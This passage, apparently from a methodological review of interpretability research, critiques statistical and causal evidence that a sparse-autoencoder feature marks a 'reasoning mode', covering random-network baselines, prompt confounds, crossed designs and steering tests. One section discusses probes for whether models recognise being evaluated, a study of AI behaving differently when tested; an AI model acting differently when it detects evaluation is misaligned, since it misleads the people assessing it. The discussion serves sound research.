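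Knockoffs would also suit the running case poorly. A filter based on average activation might well drop feature 8629, whose average is low. Even if the filter kept it, 8629 would add little to the regression, because it fires on a few percent of the answers and other features probably separate the two templates almost perfectly.

### Comparison with untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for multiple comparisons.

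The paper reproduces the mistake using Google's language model BERT with random, untrained weights. It averages each layer's activations over the tokens in each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then summarises the averages by their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Several components correlated with the sentiment label at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple comparisons to show what a careless analysis returns, and notes that the correlations are not expected to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

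In a second finding, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) predicted sentiment from the random network better than guessing, even on sentences it wasn't trained on. This finding is harder to dismiss because the relationship is real. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so reviews with different words still produce different activations. Collecting more data would make the result more statistically significant.

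The paper therefore proposes replacing the usual null hypothesis, that there is no relationship, with the hypothesis that an untrained network would do as well. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B networks with the same architecture and random weights, recording the same statistic $T$ each time, such as probe accuracy. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+\#\{b: T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

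With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The choice of comparison changed the conclusions. With 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. None did significantly better than 100 random versions of the network, although the advantage grew in the later layers. On a test of grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

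The third test measured how well Pythia-160m's activations on place names predict latitude and longitude. Here the random versions kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and had random weights only in the layers after that. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's later layers explained significantly more than that, so training had added information about geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

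Comparing a trained model with a random network measures how much the trained weights contribute beyond information already present in the input. A trained model that does no better than a random network can still contain the information. The sentiment result is also non-significant, which doesn't rule out a difference, and the rising trend hints that a larger test might separate the later layers.

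This standard is hard to meet in work on prompting conditions. The chain-of-thought and direct templates contain different words, so a random network would presumably give them different activations, and some direction in those activations might have a correlation with the template far above 0.14. A correlation with the template is therefore weak evidence that training has produced a representation of reasoning, though that doesn't matter if the goal is only to detect step-by-step prompts.

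Applying the test to SAE features also takes a lot of compute. An SAE trained on one network's activations isn't suited to a network with different weights, so each random version would need its own SAE and its own search for the best feature. The paper lists comparisons that need less compute, including randomising only some layers and rotating the activations at random. Shuffling the condition labels needs even less, but it only tests whether there is any relationship at all, so it would not catch a relationship that also appears in random networks.

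### Analytic choices as a hidden search

Researchers can also search by trying several analyses of the same feature. If someone runs six independent versions of a test on a null feature and reports only the lowest p-value, the chance that it falls below 0.05 is $1-0.95^6$, or 26%. Real versions overlap, which lowers the figure, but readers usually don't know how many were tried.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can matter in the study of circuits. He studied a single task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, which had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. He varied seven aspects of the analysis, including the method for finding the circuit, the way of disabling connections, the metric and the wording of the prompts, using only options from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced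 a circuit. A fixed set of rules then turned each circuit into a short description of where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves.

Two randomly chosen analyses gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common description, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers. Choosing the metric in advance reduced disagreement more than fixing any other aspect of the analysis, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Changing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference, so a researcher who repeated one analysis with new seeds would see stable results and could easily miss the disagreement between analyses.

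The 73.2% is partly due to circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and was itself part of the description. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The methods therefore do better than random selection, but the disagreement is still large. Some metrics also produced far fewer circuits than others, so one metric accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses instead of the planned 25%. Mahale fixed the plan before running it and reports these problems. The study covers one small model and one task, so its percentages don't apply to tests of single SAE features.

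Feature tests involve the same kinds of choices, some of which He and colleagues made in the running case. They selected the layer, feature and steering strength for each model on a validation split. They probably had little choice of layer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the SAE they used covers only layer 19. They also tried several activation scores for the ranking, then switched for the correlation test to the 20-step maximum, which they introduce as a way to quantify the early peak in their plots. If they chose the window after seeing the peak, and the plots included some of the same 200 questions, those questions weren't entirely new data, even if they came from the test set.

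Nothing suggests that they tried many windows and kept the best, but the p-value of 0.006 is close enough to the usual thresholds that a few unreported alternatives would matter. The simplest remedy is to use the activations already collected to compute and publish the correlation for every reasonable score (the first step, the mean, and the maximum over 3, 10 and 20 steps). If most of the correlations agree, the choice of window hardly matters. In a new study, the researcher can write down one score and one layer before collecting the test data, and report the others as secondary results.

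## What else differs between the two prompts

The experimenter decides which template each question goes into, so a difference that remains significant after every correction shows that the prompt changed the feature's activation, but not which part of the prompt changed it. Anything that differs between the templates besides the request for reasoning is a confound. Testing more questions can't separate a confound from the request for reasoning, because each template's wording is the same for every question.

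### The wording of the templates

The direct and chain-of-thought Llama templates in He and colleagues' appendix differ in more than the instructions about explicit reasoning, although the paper states that those instructions are the only difference between the prompts. The direct template has the system message "You are a helpful assistant." The chain-of-thought template instead casts the model as "a logical reasoning assistant" and lists three numbered steps. Unlike the direct template, it also prescribes the wording of the final answer: "Format your final response as: 'Therefore, the answer is [your answer].'" Excluding the question, the chain-of-thought template has about 50 words and the direct template has 12.

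The format sentence is a serious candidate because it comes last in the user's message, followed only by the fixed closing tokens of a Llama prompt. To rank the features, He and colleagues read each one at the end of those tokens, a few positions after the format sentence in one condition and a few positions after "without explanations" in the other. A feature that responds to a required answer format could easily have ranked near the top.

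In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) build steering directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. They warn that such prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as well as in the intended concept.

He and colleagues argue that the average difference between all activations under the two templates mixes reasoning with formatting and verbosity, and they use an SAE to separate these. The SAE may well have separate features for the answer format and the request to reason. But both features would differ between the templates, so ranking features by that difference doesn't show which is which. To distinguish them, He and colleagues rely on steering and on comparisons with other prompts.

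### Alternative prompts and pseudo-chain-of-thought

He and colleagues tested three alternative prompts, which asked the model to think carefully, to explain how it gets the answer, or to solve the problem carefully. All three activated feature 8629 more than the direct prompt did, and the researchers conclude that the feature isn't tied to a specific template. None of the three contains the numbered steps, the words "step by step" or the "logical reasoning" role, so the higher activation doesn't depend on them. But all three end with the exact format sentence used in the chain-of-thought template, and their system messages also mention the "specified format".

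He et al. also tried a "pseudo-chain-of-thought" prompt, which imitates the style of reasoning. It asks the model to restate the problem step by step in detail, using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but no calculation or intermediate reasoning, and then give the final answer. This prompt activated the feature even less than the direct prompt.

That is good evidence against several simple explanations. If the feature responded to the words "step-by-step" or "Therefore" in the prompt, this prompt should have activated it. It should also have done so if the feature responded to long answers, since a detailed restatement takes many more tokens than a bare number. The comparison with the direct prompt adds little, though. If He and colleagues used the same score as in their correlation test, the direct mean was only 0.01, and a score can't fall below zero. The drop from the prompts that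 encourage reasoning to the pseudo-chain-of-thought prompt is more informative.

The table compares the wording of all six prompts.

| Prompt | Encourages reasoning or care | Prescribes the answer sentence | Asks for the answer "directly" | Activation of feature 8629 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | No | Yes | Low |
| Pseudo-chain-of-thought | No | Not in the quoted instruction | Yes | Lowest |
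| Step by step | Yes | Yes | No | Higher |
| Think carefully | Yes | Yes | No | Higher |
| Explain | Yes | Yes | No | Higher |
| Solve carefully | Yes | Yes | No | Higher |

The three middle columns divide the prompts in the same way, so these six prompts can't show whether the feature responds to encouragement to reason, to the prescribed answer sentence, or to the absence of a request for an immediate answer. He and colleagues quote only the instruction of the pseudo-chain-of-thought prompt, not its full template, so the template may also have included the answer sentence. If it did, that would be evidence against the answer sentence as the explanation, because the feature barely activated on that prompt.

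A prompt that contains only the question, without a request for reasoning, a format sentence or the word "directly", would show whether the chain-of-thought template raises the activation or the direct template lowers it.

Repeating the search on other datasets doesn't remove the confound either. He and colleagues ranked features on GSM8K, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and on logic puzzles (from BIG-Bench Hard), and compared the top 25 from each. The published overlaps correspond to 5 shared features between GSM8K and GPQA, 4 between GSM8K and the puzzles, and 11 between GPQA and the puzzles. They used the same prompts for all three datasets, so a feature for the format sentence could appear in every list, as could a feature for reasoning. The small overlaps show that the ranking depends strongly on the questions and not only on the template's wording.

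### Crossing the instruction with the format sentence

A crossed design varies the two suspects independently. Each question goes into four templates, with either a reasoning instruction or a direct one, and with or without the format sentence. Everything else, including the system message, stays the same. Write $\bar{x}_{rf}$ for the mean score in each cell, with $r = 1$ for the reasoning instruction and $f = 1$ for the format sentence. The main effect of the instruction is its average effect over both format settings:

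$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar{x}_{10}-\bar{x}_{00})+(\bar{x}_{11}-\bar{x}_{01})\right]$$

The main effect of the format sentence is the same calculation the other way round:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar{x}_{01}-\bar{x}_{00})+(\bar{x}_{11}-\bar{x}_{10})\right]$$

The interaction is the amount by which the format sentence changes the effect of the instruction:

$$I = (\bar{x}_{11}-\bar{x}_{01})-(\bar{x}_{10}-\bar{x}_{00})$$

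Adding the two main effects gives $R+F = \bar{x}_{11}-\bar{x}_{00}$. If the two templates differ only in these two respects, this is the only difference that a study comparing them can measure. Two of the four cells below are published means, 0.01 for the direct template and 0.10 for chain of thought. The other two are invented.

| What the feature responds to | Direct, no format | Direct, format | Reasoning, no format | Reasoning, format | R | F | I |
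|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the instruction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mostly the format sentence | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.07 |

The two-template study would report a difference of 0.09 in every row, with the same correlation and the same p-value.

To test these effects, the researcher computes R, F and I for each question and divides each average by its standard error, as in the paired test. The interaction is usually the hardest to detect. Its standard error is twice that of a main effect if a question's four scores are uncorrelated. Suppose they are, and there are 200 questions, with the published standard deviations of 0.41 in cells where the feature is active and 0.13 in the others. The main effect of 0.08 in the first row is then 3.7 standard errors from zero,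 while the interaction of 0.07 in the last row is 2.1.

An interaction can also be misleading for a sparse feature, because the SAE's encoder turns negative values into zero. Suppose the value before this cut-off is −1 with neither cue, and each cue adds 0.7. The value is then −0.3 with either cue alone and 0.4 with both, so the feature is active only when both cues are present. It seems to detect the combination, even though the cues' effects add together before the cut-off. Computing the effects on the values before the cut-off avoids this problem.

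A large effect of the format sentence wouldn't necessarily refute the "reasoning mode" interpretation. A sentence that begins with "Therefore" suggests that something should come before it, so the format sentence may itself prompt the model to write out its working. The researcher should also record how often the model writes out its working in each cell. If the direct template with the format sentence produces answers without working and the feature still fires, the feature isn't marking a reasoning mode. If the model does write out its working, the result fits both interpretations.

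The crossed study would take little computation. At step 1 the score depends only on the prompt, so the model wouldn't need to generate answers except for the check on written working. Adding the system role and the numbered steps as two more factors would give 16 templates, or 3,200 prompts for 200 questions.

Matching is a simpler alternative when the researcher only wants to know about the instruction. One template could contain "Explain your reasoning before the answer" and the other "Give no reasoning before the answer", with all other text identical. Wang and colleagues build their pairs similarly. To contrast "bank" with "treasury", they give the model two lists of clues for guessing a word. Both lists might contain "money" and "finance", while only one has "teller" and only the other has "bonds". They discard pairs whose lists differ by more than two tokens in length and pairs with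 clues that give the word away. These and other filters leave only about 130 of every 500 pairs. One filter keeps only pairs whose two prompts a classifier can tell apart using the model's activations. That makes sense for building a steering direction, but it would invalidate a significance test because it selects prompts that already show the difference being tested.

### A crossed design in practice

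Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the running case. Other researchers had trained probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary user messages and taken the probes' success as evidence that models represent being evaluated. But the probes may have been detecting layout, because test questions usually have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, that user messages lack.

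Devbunova first trained a probe on this usual contrast, with 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 real user messages matched for length. She then applied it to the two missing combinations, user messages in a benchmark layout and evaluation text in a casual layout. She created the first by having a language model rewrite real user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The second came from the opening turns of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

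| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark layout | Evaluation, casual layout | User message, benchmark layout | User message, casual layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on all four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The first probe separates the two groups in its training data by 98.8 percentage points. By the formulas above, layout accounts for about 97 of those points and evaluation context for about 2. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't reacting to formal language.

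Crossing also requires care with the new prompts. The rewriting model had added answers to some of Devbunova's messages, and these answers hid part of the layout effect. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before she removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

The second probe's result is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept once layout no longer predicted the label. But its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, and a probe with 4,096 inputs can easily learn to recognise each collection. It could get 100% on the casual evaluation prompts by recognising MuTual dialogues. Testing it on a collection that was absent from training would help show whether it learned the concept or the collections. The first probe's result doesn't have this weakness, because that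 probe failed on rewritten messages that were not in its training data.

### Confounds in held-out data

Splitting a dataset into training and test parts protects against chance findings, but both parts usually contain the same confounds. For example, the punctuation feature separated AI-written from human text with an ROC area of 0.82. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* measures every feature at the last token of each text, where the AI-written texts had more full stops. The held-out texts had the same difference, so the feature did well on them too.

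The researchers found the problem by looking at where the feature fires. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations had learned the same shortcut. On 2.8 million tokens of general text, this classifier responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE feature was therefore no worse than the ordinary method, but its sparsity didn't prevent the confound. In another of their datasets, a feature for strings of numbers picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an area under the curve of 0.78.

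Even a feature with a sensible label can depend on wording. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an area of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, which kept the concept but changed the words, the area fell to 0.64.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe a case similar to the format sentence in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. They trained a classifier on SAE features to separate harmful from harmless prompts. One feature that pushed the classifier towards "harmless" fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings, which appeared mostly in the harmless examples among the synthetic training prompts. Removing the feature and retraining lowered performance on most of the test sets, because several of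 them contained the same accidental association, so a researcher who looked only at test performance would have kept the feature.

### Testing candidate reasoning features with counterexamples

Ma and colleagues looked for confounds in reasoning features on a much larger scale. They started with an argument about why SAEs might favour superficial cues. Suppose that the activations for a reasoning text have two parts:

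$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a single direction for a cue that recurs in reasoning texts, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and is spread evenly over many other directions. An SAE that penalises large codes pulls each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero.

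With $a = b = 1$, both parts are equally strong, and a reduction of 0.2 leaves the cue with a coefficient of 0.8 and so 64% of its squared size. If the varying part is spread over four directions, a typical coefficient is 0.5, and about half of that part's squared size survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, a typical coefficient is 0.1, and about 1% survives. The SAE then represents the word "wait" well but captures very little of the reasoning.

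The conclusion depends on the assumption that different pieces of reasoning share no direction apart from the cue. He et al. propose instead that many kinds of reasoning share an internal trigger. If they are right, sparsity would preserve that trigger as easily as it preserves a cue. Ma et al. describe their model as deliberately simplified and use it mainly to motivate their experiments.

Those experiments covered six models and 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning texts, either solutions to hard maths problems or worked answers to general questions, with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of web and other text. They cut all texts to 64 tokens, scored each feature by its maximum activation, and took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d as candidates. In the 14 main configurations,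 the candidates had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, at least twice the value for feature 8629.

The first experiment inserted tokens into the ordinary text. For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in reasoning texts. They then added a few of these to passages from the Pile, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, and classified each feature by the largest effect:

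| Increase in activation (Cohen's d) | p-value | Classification | Share of candidates, 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | below 0.01 | Token-driven | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | Partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | Weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | | Context-dependent | 10–55% |

In these configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven groups. The other eight configurations ranged from 43% to 96%. Choosing the best of eight insertions could have inflated these percentages only slightly, because with 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors, and few unresponsive features would reach it by chance.

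The wide range of effects matters more. Counting only increases of at least 0.5 reduces the 45–90% to 29–75%. In the two older Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of candidates reached 0.8. Inserted tokens also don't always reproduce the activation found in reasoning text. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 for reasoning text.

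A feature that responds to a cue can still represent something broader. The words "Let's break this down" are evidence that reasoning will follow, so a feature that marks the start of reasoning might reasonably fire on them wherever they occur. Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning go together in practice, so their second experiment also tested whether a feature stays active when the reasoning remains but the wording changes.

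For up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration, the language model Gemini 3 Pro received the passages that activated each feature most. It proposed what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive was text that contained no reasoning but raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original passages. A false negative was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but left activation below 5% of that maximum. The procedure ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early after three successes of each kind.

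None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations, or the 126 tested in the others, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on word problems about sharing sweets and counting erasers. It also fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf when the text was full of phrases like "I need to" and "I should". It did not fire on a paraphrase that solved the sweets problem without using the first person. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects first-person planning language, whatever the task.

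Some of these verdicts are debatable. Working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf involves some reasoning, so the feature was arguably right to fire. The language model also made the final classification, and the study included no feature already known to track reasoning, so it couldn't show how often the procedure rejects a good one. The threshold of three false negatives is also easy to meet over ten rounds. By the earlier figures from Tian and colleagues, SAE features miss roughly 8% of passages similar to the ones that activate them, so 50 paraphrases would produce about four misses even for a well-behaved feature.

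The features failed quickly, which answers part of this objection. By the researchers' count, three quarters of them failed within two rounds, or at most ten paraphrases. A feature that missed 8% of paraphrases would miss three or more out of ten only 4% of the time. The paraphrases were designed to avoid the suspected cue, so they aren't a random sample, but most of these features clearly depended heavily on particular wording. The features also depended on the dataset, which supports the same conclusion. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both reasoning datasets.

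### What this means for feature 8629

The 45–90% range isn't the probability that feature 8629 is a token detector. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning texts with unrelated web text, which differs in topic, genre and vocabulary, whereas He and colleagues compared two instructions about the same questions, which removes most of those differences. Ma and colleagues' minimum ROC area would also have excluded a feature as rarely active as 8629. They limit their conclusion to single features selected by such contrasts and leave open whether models represent reasoning across many features at once.

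In one respect, the running case is more exposed to confounds than a set of reasoning texts by many writers. Those texts vary in wording, so no cue appears in all of them, but the format sentence appears in all 200 chain-of-thought prompts and in none of the direct ones.

He and colleagues' extra prompts are a smaller test of the same kind. The pseudo-chain-of-thought prompt was meant to produce a false positive but did not activate the feature, and the three alternative prompts were paraphrases that kept it active. Both results favour their interpretation. But they tried four prompts, all written in advance, while Ma and colleagues adapted theirs to each feature until they found a counterexample.

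The most useful next tests would be to add the format sentence to the direct template, to remove it from the four prompts that activate the feature, and to attach it to a task that needs no working, such as naming the capital of France. If the feature activates on the capital question and stops activating when the sentence is removed from the reasoning prompts, then "answer format" describes it better than "reasoning mode".

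## What interventions add to a correlation

Even if a crossed design showed that feature 8629 responds to the request for reasoning and not to the format sentence, it would not show whether the feature affects the answer. Testing that requires changing the feature while keeping the prompt the same.

### Three structures with the same correlation

Suppose the chain-of-thought template makes a feature fire more often and also makes the model write out its working. At least three causal structures would produce this pattern.

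| Role of the feature | Structure | Steering under the direct prompt | Ablation under the chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the effect | template → feature → written working | Working appears | Working disappears |
| By-product | template → feature; template → something else → written working | No change | No change |
| One of several redundant routes | template → feature → written working; template → something else → written working | Working appears | No change |

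The template affects the feature the same way in every row, so the activation scores, correlation and p-value are also the same.

Steering activates a feature where the behaviour would otherwise be absent, to test whether the feature is sufficient to produce it. Ablation removes the feature where the behaviour would otherwise occur, to test whether the feature is necessary. A feature can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, if a model writes out its working only when two features are active together, ablating either one stops the behaviour, but steering with only one doesn't produce it.

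### Steering with feature 8629

He and colleagues steer by adding a constant to the feature's value before the encoder's cut-off. They decode the altered code and the original code, and add the difference between the two to the model's activations. Only one feature has changed, so everything else cancels and the result is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \bigl[\phi(a_k+\alpha m_k)-\phi(a_k)\bigr]\,d_k$$

where $a_k$ is feature $k$'s value before the cut-off, $m_k$ is the average absolute size of that value, and $d_k$ is the feature's direction in the decoder. For feature 8629 they set the strength $\alpha$ to 15. They made the change only in the first generation step, at the last position of the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the GSM8K test set:

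| Prompt | Steering | Accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 24.5% | 17 |
| Direct | Random features | 26.1% | 29 |
| Direct | Average difference between the templates | 68.4% | 88 |
| Direct | Feature 8629 | 73.3% | 83 |
| Chain of thought | None | 79.3% | 234 |
| Chain of thought | Feature 8629 | 84.1% | 227 |

Steering with the feature raised accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%. If the feature were only a by-product, accuracy would have stayed near 24.5%, so the result is strong evidence against that explanation, at least for a push of this size. Disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the increase either, because 73.3% is about 14 standard deviations above the average of ten runs with random features, where the standard deviation was 3.4 points.

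Random features are a weak comparison, though, because most features in the dictionary have nothing to do with how an answer begins. A stricter comparison would use other features that differ between the templates about as much as feature 8629 does. He and colleagues already steered with such features during their search, so publishing those results would show whether it stands out.

The row for the average difference between the templates is a different, stricter comparison. He and colleagues took the activations at the last prompt token under each template, averaged the difference over training questions, and added that direction without using an SAE. The direction includes everything that differs between the templates, even the format sentence, and adding it produces 90% of the gain from feature 8629. The steering result therefore doesn't show that the SAE isolated reasoning from the rest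 of the template in this model. The SAE mattered much more in other models. In Gemma-3-4B, adding the average difference raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 16.2%, while steering with ten SAE features raised it to 74.0%.

A researcher could also use the crossed templates to compute one direction from the reasoning instruction and another from the format sentence, then steer the model with each on the direct prompt. If the format direction alone made the model write out its working, that would support the objection that the format sentence prompts reasoning by itself.

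### Starting a worked solution

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the feature takes part in the arithmetic, because the feature may start written reasoning without performing any of it. He and colleagues examined the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Without steering, the most likely tokens began bare answers, such as "$", "16" and "12", but with steering the most likely token was "Let", a common opening for a worked solution.

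A rough calculation shows that this would be enough. Suppose steering turns a share $s$ of the direct answers into ordinary worked solutions, which are right 79.3% of the time, and leaves the rest at 24.5%. Accuracy is then

$$24.5 + s\,(79.3-24.5)$$

and reaches 73.3% when $s$ is 0.89. If steering made the model write out its working on nine questions in ten, the whole gain would follow from abilities the model already had.

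The simplest check is to begin the model's reply with "Let" without steering. If accuracy rises to about 73%, a one-word change to the output has as much effect as steering the feature. This outcome is plausible because Wang and Zhou (2024), cited by He and colleagues, brought out step-by-step reasoning without prompting for it by changing how a model's output tokens are chosen. The opposite check is to steer but force the reply to begin with the token the unsteered model would have chosen. Any remaining gain must come from the altered activations at the last prompt position, which later tokens can still attend to.

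The timing fits this account, because steering loses most of its effect after the first step, when a direct answer has usually begun. But the timing would be the same if the model had to enter a broader reasoning state before answering, so it can't be used to distinguish the two accounts. He et al. call the feature a trigger for a reasoning mode. The evidence that it is a trigger is good, but showing that there is also a "mode" beyond the opening words would require finding an effect of the feature that the word "Let" doesn't have.

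### Suppressing features in Qwen3-4B

He et al. also tested the opposite intervention, but in another model and on a group of features. In Qwen3-4B, they subtracted the contribution of the 25 top-ranked features at layer 29 from the activations throughout the prompt and the answer. They used validation questions to set the size of the subtraction for each dataset. Accuracy under the chain-of-thought prompt fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic puzzles.

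They report no random-feature control for this subtraction test. A control matters more here than in the steering test, because many kinds of damage can make a model worse at arithmetic, but few will make a model that has been told to answer directly start solving problems correctly. The SAE for this model keeps 192 features active at each position, so 25 features could be a sizeable part of the representation. Subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing, so the random features should be about as active as the 25, and the size of the subtraction should be tuned in the same way.

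Answer length is another problem. He and colleagues point out that answers stay long under suppression, averaging 479 tokens on GSM8K compared with 421 before, and take this as a sign that the model keeps writing but reasons less reliably. But the published lengths suggest a limit of 512 tokens. On the science questions in GPQA, this model's chain-of-thought answers average 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, and its accuracy is 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Both figures would make sense if the limit cut off most answers before they reached a conclusion.

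If the same limit applied on GSM8K, it could explain much of the fall in accuracy. Suppose that answers which reach a conclusion average 370 tokens, an invented figure, and that all the others stop at 512. The overall averages of 421 tokens for ordinary answers and 479 for suppressed ones would then mean that 64% of ordinary answers finish, compared with only 23% of suppressed ones. Suppression would cut accuracy to 23% or less just by making more answers hit the limit. The logic puzzles are better evidence, because their answers varied far more in length and became shorter under suppression, yet accuracy fell by 36 points. Reporting the share of answers that reached a conclusion would show whether the limit explains the fall on GSM8K.

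### Steering results that point the other way

Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three of their candidate reasoning features and found no improvement. Although He and colleagues also tested this model, the two experiments had little else in common.

| | He and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose the features | Largest difference between two templates, then steering tests on training questions | Largest difference between reasoning texts and general web text |
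| Features steered at once | 10 | 1 |
| Layer | 31 | 22 |
| Strength | Tuned on validation questions | Twice the feature's maximum activation |
| Timing | First generation step only | No single step specified |
| Largest gain or loss | GSM8K, 18.2% to 70.9% | GPQA, 37.9% to 13.6% |

The change in the last row is not minimal, though Ma and colleagues describe the changes that way in their abstract. The other two features took GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 20.2% and 33.3%. The percentages fit 198 questions, so the two large falls are about six and four standard errors. Accuracy of 13.6% is well below guessing, which suggests that the steered model often failed to give a valid answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the same features took accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. Those percentages fit 30 questions, so a fall to 20.0% means two fewer correct answers.

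The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The large gains reported by He and colleagues come from questions that the model can solve if it writes out its working, under a prompt that tells it not to. A feature that starts a worked solution can help a lot in that setting. On GPQA, the only benchmark in both experiments, their steering changed Gemma-3-12B's accuracy only from 32.3% to 33.3%. Neither team found that steering helped this model on hard science questions.

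Ma and colleagues argue that steering is an unreliable test for reasoning features, whatever the result. Steering with a feature that only detects "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often and change how the answer continues. They also cite work in which simple additions to the wording of an answer substantially improved benchmark scores. Their own null result has a similar weakness, because strong steering at a fixed, untuned strength can damage the model's output even if weaker steering in the same direction would have helped.

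### Why activation data don't determine the effect of an intervention

Guo and colleagues ask whether better observational data could replace interventions. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ an output that depends on them, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta$ to $H$. If the edit is small, its average effect is

$$\text{attribution} = E\bigl[\Delta \cdot \nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

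where the gradient $\nabla F$ gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each activation.

Running the model on natural prompts reveals the value of $F$ only at the activations those prompts produce. Suppose there are two prompts, with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the difference between them. Now replace $F$ with

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x-x_1)$$

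The added term is zero on both prompts, whatever the value of $t$, so every correlation, p-value or classifier calculated from these activations and outputs stays the same. But the effect of pushing the activations one unit along $v$ increases by $t$, which can be any number, positive or negative.

Adding prompts rules out more directions, but $n$ prompts can cover at most $n-1$. The 400 prompts in the running case cover at most 399 of the 4,096 dimensions at one position. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11 that shared a task, an answer and a length. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's norm lay outside the directions covered by the data.

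The result has limits. A very large and varied set of prompts might cover every direction, and the outputs would then constrain the slopes as well. The argument also treats $F_t$ as a possible model, while in practice there is one model, and its weights are available. Guo and colleagues' remedy relies on this second point. They compute the gradient, which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

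### Three sources of error

Guo and colleagues compare the attribution with the prediction of a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's activation, to see how wrong an observational prediction can be. They show that the gap splits exactly into three terms and give a small example of each.

| Term | Source of the error | Example | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
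| Stein residual | The slope from one prompt to another differs from the local slope at each prompt | Activation is −1 or 1, output is $x^3$, edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Something else moves with the feature in the data, but the intervention leaves it alone | Activation is $(X, X)$, output is the second coordinate, edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | The size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together | Activation is 0 or 2, output is $x^2/4$, edit sets the activation to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

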